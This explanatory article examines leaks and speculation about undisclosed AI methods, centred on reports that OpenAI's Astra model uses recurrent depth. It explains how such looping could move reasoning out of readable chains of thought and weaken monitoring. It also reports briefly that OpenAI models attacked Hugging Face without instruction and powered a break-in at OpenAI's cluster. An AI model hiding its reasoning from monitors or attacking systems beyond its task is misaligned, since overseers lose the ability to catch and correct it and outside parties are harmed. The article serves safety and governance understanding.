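# How Public Speculation About Undisclosed AI Methods Affects Safety and Competition

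## What AI companies keep secret and how pieces of it get out

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For years, the companies that built the strongest models described their methods in research papers, but most have since stopped. Rivals, safety researchers, journalists and lawmakers still want to know how the models are made, so they piece the methods together from leaks, stray remarks and guesswork, and some of them act on their conclusions. An undisclosed method is a way of building, training or running a model that its developer has not published. The public usually learns of such a method through a fragmentary leak, an unauthorised and incomplete piece of information such as a code name or a single design feature.

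### What a method consists of

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then transforms in sequence. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The transformations depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of stored numbers that begin as random values. During training, the developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights little by little to improve its predictions.

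Before they answer, reasoning models write out intermediate steps as text, called a chain of thought. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, calls this a "scratchpad". The model runs the text back through all its layers to produce the next step, and repeats this until it reaches an answer (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*). A longer chain uses more computing power, but a developer can often get better answers from the same model by running more steps. People can also read the chain, so companies check it for signs of misbehaviour. This makes the chain a large part of a model's monitorability, which is how far overseers can detect misbehaviour from what they can observe.

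*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and counts the architecture and the training procedure as algorithms. A method therefore covers the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), the training data and how the developers filtered it, the training procedure, and how the model uses computing power when it answers.

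A model's weights are the finished product, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without knowing how its makers chose the data. A rival who knows the method but has no weights still has to gather the data and pay for the training. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of one such training run at close to $1 billion.

Companies advertise capabilities, meaning what the finished model can do. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around logic puzzles. The page describes the method in one general sentence about years of research and large investments in training.

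### How publication narrowed

In 2019 OpenAI published enough detail about its model GPT-2 for another laboratory to work from, but held back the weights of the larger versions for some months. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the size of all four versions, from 117 million parameters in 12 layers to 1,542 million in 48. It also gives the vocabulary (50,257 tokens), the length of text the model could take in at once (1,024 tokens) and the batch size in training. For the training text, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept only links with at least three "karma" (a score based on other users' votes), an easily checked sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. Removing duplicates and everything from Wikipedia left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes.

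A year later the size of the next model was still public. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, notes that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. That changed in March 2023 with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model as a Transformer, the standard layered design for language models, trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI withheld further detail on architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

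OpenAI was careful about what it disclosed in one of that report's charts. The company had predicted GPT-4's final error rate from much smaller models, using a formula of the form $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $L$ is the error and $C$ is the computing power used for training. The chart plots the prediction against the result, but OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's computing power equals 1, so readers can see that the forecast was accurate but can't work out how much computing power the company used.

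By 2026 the main public document about a new model was the system card, in which a developer reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training is two short paragraphs that could describe almost any recent OpenAI model. The safety results are long and detailed, and some are unflattering, such as the finding that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it. European law requires a little more disclosure. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a form under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest of three bands. It named one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and said that earlier models, including GPT-5.6, had generated some of the training data. The Reddit rule of 2019 gave enough detail to roughly rebuild the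 dataset it described, but this summary does not.

Other companies have moved the same way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 average is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers rewrote the criteria and added some secretive companies, including xAI. Still, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than the year before. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power and were much more willing to publish test results, as in the Astra documents. Companies that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose flagship models anyone could download, averaged only 30.

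OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. A Fudan University summary of the index reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made only four fully open-source.

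AI companies have a clear commercial motive for secrecy. Kembery writes that giving away the architecture, weights and data of a model that cost billions would be "financial suicide". Delaney and Acharya add that a company may keep a strong model in-house, because selling access would give competitors a tool for speeding up their own research. Outsiders may then not know that the model exists.

### Four grades of leaked information

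The least revealing leaks show only that something works. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post, left in a public data store, about an unreleased Anthropic model named Claude Mythos. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and described it as "a step change" in performance. Nobody outside the company learned how it had built the model, but competitors learned that such a jump was possible, which is useful to know when deciding whether to spend heavily looking for one.

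A leak of the second grade reveals a method's general approach. In September 2026, shortly before Astra's launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked the model to recurrent depth, a design that passes data through the same layers several times before producing a token. A rival who reads this knows which design to investigate, but still has to work out which layers to repeat, how many times, and how to keep the training stable. The 2023 rumours about Q*, an OpenAI research project, fell between the first and second grades.

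The third grade is the recipe, which gives sizes, data sources, training stages and settings in enough detail for a competent team to follow. The GPT-2 paper, which OpenAI chose to publish, came close to being a recipe. Leaked recipes are rare, and OpenAI never confirmed the best-known candidate, a purported specification of GPT-4 that circulated in 2023.

The artefact itself, the code or the weights, is at the top. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and accidentally included a file that let anyone reconstruct the source code. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this exposed more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, and that other developers had copied the project over 40,000 times by the time Anthropic took it down. It was the company's second slip within days, after the Mythos draft (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly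 leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026). Engineers dissected the code within hours and found features that Anthropic had built but not yet released (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). People who have an artefact can often work out the recipe from it, but NDTV reported that these files did not include model weights. The engineers therefore learned how Anthropic builds the software around its model, not how it trains the model.

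Most fragmentary leaks belong to the two lower grades, probably because an employee can tell a reporter in one sentence that a model exists or that it loops through its layers. A recipe takes pages to describe, and an artefact gets out only if somebody copies or misplaces a file.

### How the information gets out

Press reports that rely on unnamed staff are the most visible channel, and the Astra story came out this way. Such reports often draw replies that can reveal more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X, where by Kahn's account he defended the company's record on monitoring chains of thought and promised more detail on the architecture later. Pachocki has also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders use open statements like this in the same way they use leaks.

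Accidents account for some of the largest exposures. Fortune (2026) reported that the Mythos draft was among close to 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could search, and that Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing system. Delaney and Acharya report that in January 2025 security researchers found a way into the databases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that in July a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. They also describe a deliberate break-in in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

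Information that spreads through job moves is harder to document. Researchers who change employers remember which approaches worked and, just as useful, which ones failed. A confidentiality agreement can forbid them to take files, but it can do little to change what they think is worth trying.

Outsiders can also look for clues without inside help by timing a model's answers, studying its mistakes and comparing its price with the cost of computing power. Stanford HAI notes that independent estimates of training compute remain possible although companies have stopped reporting parameter counts. Purchases and suppliers' remarks help too. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* draws on a comment by the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia that Astra was training on about 100,000 Nvidia processors. It also draws on reports that OpenAI had bought tens of thousands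 of Mac computers, which Raschka takes to be practice machines on which the model learned to operate a desktop. Price is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cheap model may have an efficient design, be small, or be sold at a loss to win customers.

### Leaks, inferences, guesses and hoaxes

A leak comes from a person or a file inside the company. An inference is a conclusion about a method, drawn from something anyone can observe. A guess has no particular evidence behind it, and a hoax is an invention presented as news. These labels describe where a claim came from, not whether it is true, since a source can garble a leak and a guess can turn out right. But people who repeat a claim tend to leave out the label.

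Discussion of Astra quickly mixed leaks, inferences and informed guesses. The Information's report was a leak. Raschka then judged it "highly likely" that the model loops through its layers, citing the report, good results for the technique in earlier studies and Pachocki's remark about depth. That is an inference, and Raschka concedes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the remark equally well. Raschka also believes that better training recipes and data explain most of Astra's success, but this is closer to an informed guess, and Raschka labels it as opinion.

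Useful evidence for a leak includes a document traceable to the company's own systems, a second source with separate access, or an admission. The Mythos story had a traceable document and an admission, since Fortune asked an outside expert to examine the files and Anthropic acknowledged them. The evidence for the Astra report was weaker. Kahn wrote that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which implies some use, but Raschka still counted the design as officially unconfirmed and noted that anyone could check if the weights were published. An inference should instead be tested by asking whether a different method would produce the same observation.

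Dates and official records expose many hoaxes. *GPT-6 Multimodal Architecture Release* (2026), an anonymous web page dated 6 March 2026, describes a launch of GPT-6 that morning with an architecture called "Continuous Streaming Multimodality". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its summary of the training data lists web pages collected as late as May. The fake page also gives more specific details about architecture than OpenAI's system card does, so technical detail is a poor guide to whether a claim is genuine.

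People who accept that these fragments matter disagree about how to handle them. Defenders of secrecy argue that spreading details of a method helps rivals and malicious users build dangerous systems sooner. Others see leaks and open speculation as a check on companies that would otherwise make risky design choices without outsiders being able to object. Supporters of structured partial disclosure want developers to release chosen facts about a method to chosen recipients at set times, under rules fixed in advance.

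## The September 2026 report on OpenAI's Astra model

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, Astra, with recurrent depth, and that this design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Before OpenAI released Astra two days later, safety researchers accused the company of exceeding a limit that the industry had agreed on, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused. Much of the argument was about how many times Astra passes data through the same layers, a number that OpenAI has never published.

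### From the leak to Pachocki's essay

The article was behind a paywall, so most people learned of it from its headline and other people's summaries. The same day, OpenAI announced in a blog post that Astra would ship with extra monitoring to catch misbehaviour, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (*OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique*, 2026). Within hours, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded in *Red Alert* (2026), declaring OpenAI "poised to cross an AI safety redline".

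Pachocki answered on X on Wednesday 2 September. That day, in *Astra*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) speculated that OpenAI might have planted the story to get awkward news out early and misjudged the reaction. No evidence for this has appeared.

On Thursday 3 September OpenAI published the system card and released the model to "a limited set of organizations" (Willison, 2026). Paying ChatGPT users were due to get access over the following days. The first reactions therefore came from people who had neither used Astra nor seen OpenAI's tests of it. On Sunday 6 September Pachocki published a long essay, *An Alien Mind*, on why OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor models by reading their chains of thought.

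### How recurrent depth works

The number of layers in an ordinary language model, called its depth, limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. A developer can add layers, but each one brings its own weights, which take up memory. With recurrent depth, the developer runs some of the existing layers again, using the same weights.

Researchers have known the idea for about ten years. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old*, a post on a security blog, traces it to Alex Graves's 2016 work at DeepMind on networks that vary how long they compute. In 2018 a Google Brain team applied it to transformers in *Universal Transformers*. Their model repeats a single layer, as Raschka explains. After each pass, a small trained function gives every token a "halting probability". The model adds up each token's probabilities and stops processing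 the token once the sum crosses a threshold, so one token may go through the layer twice and a harder one four times. The number of passes has a fixed maximum.

The version that matters most for Astra came from Geiping and colleagues in February 2025. flyingpenguin identifies their paper as the academic work to which The Information's reporters traced the technique. The researchers trained a fairly small model, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It has eight distinct layers in three groups. Two opening layers turn the input $x$ into an internal representation $e$. Four shared layers then run again and again, and each time they take in both $e$ and the result of the previous pass. Two closing layers turn the final result into a prediction of the next token. With $P$, $R$ and $C$ for the three groups and $r$ for the number of passes:

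$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

During training the researchers picked $r$ at random so that the model could work with different numbers of passes. Whoever runs the finished model chooses the number, for example 8, 32 or 64. With 32 passes, the eight layers do as much computation as 132 layers used once each (2 + 4 × 32 + 2). On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scores levelled off after about eight passes, but on school mathematics and programming problems they kept improving with further passes. Raschka describes another 2025 study with a similar pattern, in which looping hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved its answers to mathematics problems with several steps.

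For any model of this kind, the number of layer steps per token is easy to work out. If a model has $L$ layers and runs $k$ of them $r$ times, it performs

$$N = (L - k) + kr$$

layer steps. Take a hypothetical model with 100 layers that runs 40 of them three times. It performs 60 + 120 = 180 layer steps per token. If its developer raises the number of passes to fifty, it performs 60 + 2,000 = 2,060, more than eleven times as many, with exactly the same weights. "Recurrent depth" is the correct name for both versions, so a leak that gives only the name leaves open which of them the company has built.

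A repeated layer needs about as much computing power as a new one, so by Raschka's account the direct saving from looping is in memory. Kahn, by contrast, cited studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka's main example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model released in July 2026, which runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass improved the results too little to justify the extra computing power, and that more passes made training slower and less stable. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether large models behave the same way, but if they do, the computing power required may be enough to discourage companies from looping fifty times.

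### Why looping can move reasoning out of the text

When an ordinary transformer processes a new token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. A result that first appears at layer 90 can reach layer 10 only if the model writes it out as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. A calculation with more sequential steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through text, where people can read it.

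Looping adds a second way for the output of later layers to return to earlier ones. If the repeated section runs from layer 31 to layer 70, the output of layer 70 returns to layer 31 as a list of numbers, without the model writing any text. In the hypothetical model, three passes add 80 layer steps per token that produce no text, and fifty passes add 1,960. The model can still write a chain of thought, as Raschka points out about the design of Geiping and colleagues. But it may need a shorter one, because it can do more of the work before each token. Researchers informally call reasoning carried in these numbers "neuralese".

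Counting layer steps gives a rough idea of how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without putting it into words. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops a more careful measure of this amount, which is called opaque serial depth. Redwood took the concept from a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

Even a low number of passes may not firmly limit how much hidden reasoning a model can do. A model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers looped models in which an early pass on a new token can read what a late pass stored for a previous one. The cache then carries information from later layers back to earlier ones, so hidden reasoning could build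 up over a whole answer, however few passes each token receives. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra's cache works. The Nanbeige team tried sharing the cache between passes, which halved its size, but the model performed worse and they released the version with separate caches.

### What The Information reported

flyingpenguin gives the fullest public account of the article. The technical claims came from a single unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development". This person said that OpenAI used recurrence both in training Astra and in running it, and that the company had limited its use to keep the chain of thought legible. The source also said that a related model had powered the agents behind a break-in at OpenAI's own computing cluster in July. The reporters cited no internal document or description of the architecture. They added that no major commercial language model had used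 the technique before.

The blog post argues that OpenAI could hardly keep secret a technique with published papers and code, when people were downloading Nanbeige about 40,000 times a month. The technique was already public, but the leak disclosed that OpenAI had chosen to use it in its most important model. The post also goes too far in claiming that Pachocki disputed the technique's novelty, which he didn't mention in his reply.

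The limit was reported from the first day, and Shopifreaks' short summary included it, along with a worry among researchers inside and outside OpenAI that rivals wouldn't hold to it. But non-subscribers saw a headline about security concerns and a blurb about models that will "reveal less" of their thinking. Elsewhere in the article, in a sentence Raschka quotes, the reporters wrote that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning". That phrase covers both a model that hides some of its reasoning and one that hides all of it, which pose very different problems for an overseer.

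### What readers inferred

Many readers concluded that Astra thinks in neuralese. Chivers wrote that safety experts consider Astra's extra thinking "off the scratchpad" a step towards it, which was a fair summary of what they feared. Kahn went further, stating that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language, but Astra also writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors read. The original source had said that OpenAI limited the technique to protect visibility. By 5 September, the technology site TNW had mentioned reports of almost the opposite, that OpenAI might have deliberately limited visibility into Astra's outputs to improve its capabilities (TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026)).

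Tech Brew's *Astra’s black box problem* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, warning that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The alarm arose from an incident in July, which Greenblatt had helped investigate, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to piece together what happened. He called OpenAI's use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless".

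Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Marcus used the same word and pointed to a July 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Around forty researchers, including Pachocki, signed it. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations. Its lead author, Tomek Korbak, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out.

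Korbak and colleagues argued that readable chains of thought give overseers a valuable but fragile view of what a model is doing. They warned that models that reason internally might not need to put their thoughts into words, citing Geiping and colleagues' model as an example. By TNW's account, they asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards. They also wanted developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. flyingpenguin adds a recommendation that developers document any decision to adopt an architecture that reasons internally.

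None of these requests amounts to a ban, so "red line" overstates what the signatories had agreed to. OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability and published unflattering results, but it hasn't publicly explained its decision to use recurrent depth, and the paper supports the critics on that point. Adler may have had an unwritten norm in mind, since no major company had been known to ship such a model before. But nobody can say how many passes would break an unwritten norm.

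### What OpenAI confirmed

The only technical fact in Pachocki's reply on X was that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph shows all the operations in a model and how they depend on each other. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another, so it includes repeated passes as well as distinct layers.

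This rules out the more frightening accounts. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, the hypothetical model with 180 layer steps would fit Pachocki's description and the one with 2,060 would exceed the limit tenfold. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of steps, and they can't check the ratio itself. As Raschka conceded, the ratio also doesn't establish that Astra loops at all.

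Pachocki was describing the models as they were in September 2026. The design by Geiping and colleagues lets the operator choose the number of passes after training. If Astra works similarly, OpenAI could raise the number later without building a new model, and outsiders might not notice.

The OpenAI researchers who spoke of a limited use of looping came closer to confirming the leak. By Kahn's account, they were criticising The Information for causing undue alarm, but like the unnamed source, they said the limit was meant to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI still hasn't disclosed which layers it repeats, how many times it repeats them, or how much the technique contributes to Astra's performance.

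### Raschka's technical reading

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, had posted a first response some hours before Pachocki did. He called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and suggested that the reporters might have misunderstood it or confused it with something else. He argues that a repeated layer, like any other layer, adds hidden computation before the next token. This does not prevent the model from writing out its reasoning. A looped model might need fewer written steps because it does more per token, but so might a larger model.

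In the longer article of 9 September, Raschka supports this with a comparison from OpenAI's previous generation of models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and nobody took Sol's shorter chains as a sign of hidden reasoning. Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol for the same accuracy. Raschka thinks it probably makes fewer mistakes and so has less backtracking to write down. An August 2026 experiment tested a different kind of recurrence, in which a model carries its final internal state from one token to the next. The chains of thought became shorter at first, but the effect disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

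The comparison between Luna and Sol is good evidence that a short chain of thought doesn't show that a model is looped. It is less reassuring about oversight, because a shorter text gives an overseer less to examine, whatever made it short. Raschka accepts only one worry as valid, that looped models might present "fake" reasoning more often than others, and finds no strong evidence of it. The critics' concern was broader, since a chain of thought can be honest and still leave out what matters. Looping also differs from size in practice, because a developer who wants twice as many ordinary layers has to train a larger model, while one whose model already loops may only have to change a setting.

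### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Although Astra was harder to monitor, OpenAI reported in the system card that it was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to act as its developers intend. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes this as a seesaw on which models may become safer while becoming harder to monitor.

According to The Deep View's *Why Astra's opacity problem could force a pause*, OpenAI's explanation was that Astra is smarter, so it solves problems in fewer steps and doesn't need to write everything down on simpler tasks. At a press briefing, Pachocki called the loss "largely just a general consequence of increasing intelligence" and said OpenAI was working on making its models write more. Korbak also attributed the loss to "a jump in intelligence", and ruled out architecture changes and direct training pressure on the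 chain of thought.

OpenAI rewards a model for good results but avoids grading its chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why this works less well than it did, and recurrent depth isn't among them. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, calls to software tools and exchanges with other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

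Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that capability explained a large part of the decline but doubted that it explained all of it. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, he argued that the drop was too large to fit the earlier trend and that nobody seemed to have predicted it. Other possible causes included recurrent depth and the training data, which by 2026 may have contained many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought.

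Outside tests support the claim that Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning jumped. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes. Mowshowitz would have expected five to nine minutes from Astra's general abilities. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and arrived at a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra scored near the test's maximum. The same researchers had earlier forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

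These results show that Astra can do far more unwritten reasoning than people expected, but they can't show why, because better pretraining and looping would each raise the figure. The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use looping, which outsiders can't do at Astra's scale.

OpenAI's later research slightly complicates its September explanation. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study that Pachocki helped supervise, found that both better prediction of text after pretraining, as Pachocki had said, and "some architectural changes" improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. Pachocki had claimed on X only that monitoring was getting harder for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". That can still be right, since the decline could continue in models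 that don't loop. Korbak had flatly ruled out architecture in Astra's case, which is harder to reconcile with the finding. However, the study's summary doesn't attribute any particular share of Astra's drop to the model's design.

### Who changed their minds and who still objected

The depth figure and the release calmed some of the alarm. On 7 September Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, wrote that the leak had briefly made the situation look even more alarming than it was. A day later, *Astra is hard to monitor* said that some people had read too much into the story, that Astra used only a small amount of recurrent depth, and that OpenAI was "playing with matches" but hadn't burned the house down. But Mowshowitz now worried more about the general decline in monitorability, and thought that if capability gains alone were behind it, chain-of-thought monitoring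 was unlikely to last another year without active efforts to improve it.

Others accepted that Astra itself might be readable enough but objected to the precedent. Several experts told Kahn they feared that once OpenAI had made the technique normal, other companies would adopt it and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki directly that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with proper technical specifications.

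Pachocki's figure doesn't address this objection, because it describes OpenAI's models and the critics were worried about other companies' models. OpenAI's limit is also voluntary and unpublished. A competitor that wanted to show the same restraint wouldn't know how many passes to allow, and could decide that its own, deeper model was still acceptable. However, the critics had no evidence in September that any rival planned to go further. They were predicting how companies would behave under competitive pressure.

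Pachocki also feared a race, but one started by the reporting. Pachocki's reply on X began, "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." Raschka takes "confused reporting" to mean the passage about obscuring some or all of the reasoning. Pachocki didn't explain how an article could start a race, but it seems that rivals would first have to believe that OpenAI had given up readable reasoning, or that hidden reasoning was behind Astra's strong results. Fear of falling behind would then have to lead them to adopt deeper looping than they otherwise would have, and this would have to make their models harder to monitor.

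Kokotajlo and the experts who spoke to Kahn predicted a similar outcome from OpenAI's decision to use the technique. If they are right, a clearer article would have done little to prevent the race, because competitors would have copied OpenAI once they learned of the design from any source, including the fuller description that Pachocki had promised to publish.

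## The case for secrecy and the information hazards behind it

If competitors copy a risky design as soon as they hear of it, as Kokotajlo and others feared after the Astra report, the safest course may be to keep them from hearing of it. People who favour secrecy about AI methods reason this way, and they object to public guesswork as well as to leaks. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some methods are dangerous when careless or malicious people use them.
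2. Knowing that a method works is a large part of what a rival needs in order to copy it.
3. Nobody can withdraw a fact once it is public.
4. Developers often can't tell in advance which of their methods are dangerous.

If all four are true, a developer who is unsure about a method should keep quiet, and outsiders should avoid working it out in public.

A method can be dangerous because it makes a model harder to control. A company that copied looping from OpenAI but used many more passes and no monitors might build a model it couldn't oversee. A method can also make a harmful ability easier to obtain, and such abilities can spread quickly. In September 2026, six months after the leaked draft revealed that Claude Mythos existed, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rivalled Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).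 Anthropic's lead was short, though there is no evidence that the leak helped Z.ai.

### Types of information hazard

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. A rumour that wrongly describes how a model works is therefore not an information hazard, even if it causes harm.

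Specific details create what Bostrom calls a data hazard. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The equivalent for an AI method is a leaked recipe or artefact, such as the training settings or the weights. Such a leak could do the most damage, but few have happened.

An idea hazard is an idea that can cause harm even when it is shared without details. A well-prepared developer who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to achieve it. Most leaks about AI methods are of this type. The Mythos draft revealed that a jump in performance was possible, and The Information's article named a design that OpenAI apparently thought good enough for its most important model. How much such news helps a rival depends on the method.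 The news may be all the rival needs if there is one obvious way to get the result, but if the result depended on a clever trick, many capable people will start searching for it without knowing where to look.

An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to ideas or data that are already public. An adversary must search many options for the few that work, and anyone who points out the promising ones shortens the search. The Astra report did this for the paper by Geiping and colleagues. Readers had little reason to single it out from thousands of other public papers on language models, but after the report they believed that OpenAI had used the paper's central idea in Astra. This hazard exists even though, as flyingpenguin correctly objected, the technique was never a secret.

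Knowing which ideas deserve attention can save a company many tests. Suppose only one of 1,000 published ideas will give it the improvement it wants. Testing them in random order would take about 500 tests on average, but if a leak narrowed the field to ten, it would take five or six. The real saving would be smaller, because researchers don't search at random and can try many ideas on small models with little compute. A rival that had already tested looping would gain little from the leak except confidence.

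Bostrom also distinguishes harm to a competitor from harm to everyone. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival gains an advantage by learning something. A development hazard is the risk that progress in some field leads to harmful capabilities, regardless of who is competing. If another company copies Astra's design and takes OpenAI's customers, the harm to OpenAI is competitive, and outsiders have no particular duty to prevent it. They have a reason to stay quiet only if the design could harm people outside the company. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, it cited competition and safety in the same sentence, so readers couldn't tell how much of the secrecy served each purpose.

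### How public guesses add up

People can work out more than any one leaker has revealed by combining clues from different sources. Intelligence officers call this the mosaic effect. In Astra's case, the unnamed source supplied the design, Pachocki gave an upper limit on its depth, and Nvidia's chief executive gave the number of processors. The Nanbeige team had already published its doubts about a third pass. Raschka put most of this together in one article. The result was a plausible sketch of a very large model that repeats some of its layers a few times, which none of the sources had described in full.

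If three independent clues each rule out nine-tenths of the possible designs, any one of them reduces 1,000 candidates to 100, but all three together leave only one. Speculation can also draw out new clues, as it did when Pachocki answered the Astra story with a depth figure. Any employee who sees a wrong theory spreading has the same temptation to correct it.

But the arithmetic only works if the clues are true and independent. A hundred posts that repeat the same leak provide only one clue, and a false clue can rule out the right design. By the fifth day, some accounts of Astra had turned OpenAI's reported limit on looping into a deliberate limit on visibility. Anyone who built on that version would have looked for a very different model. OpenAI hasn't published the design, so nobody outside the company knows how accurate the public reconstruction is.

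### Silence as the default

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, adopted a formal policy that its executive director, Nate Soares, called "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release would improve safety in a specific way.

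Soares's main reason was that nobody can predict where a basic insight will lead. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but can't make them faster, so publishing it carries no risk. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it when they invented the systems that can. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own work would resemble, and finding out might take years.

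Soares also reported that some of the researchers had been avoiding promising ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas were safe to share. They found they could think more freely in closed MIRI meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares argued that a public research programme in effect limits people to looking for ideas that are safe to publish, and that the most valuable ideas may not be among them.

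The policy also kept options open, since MIRI could still publish a secret result later or share it with a few trusted groups. The value of waiting can be put in a simple formula. Suppose that publishing a method now would bring a benefit $B$, but that there is a probability $p$ that it would also cause a harm $H$. The expected value of publishing is

$$B - pH$$

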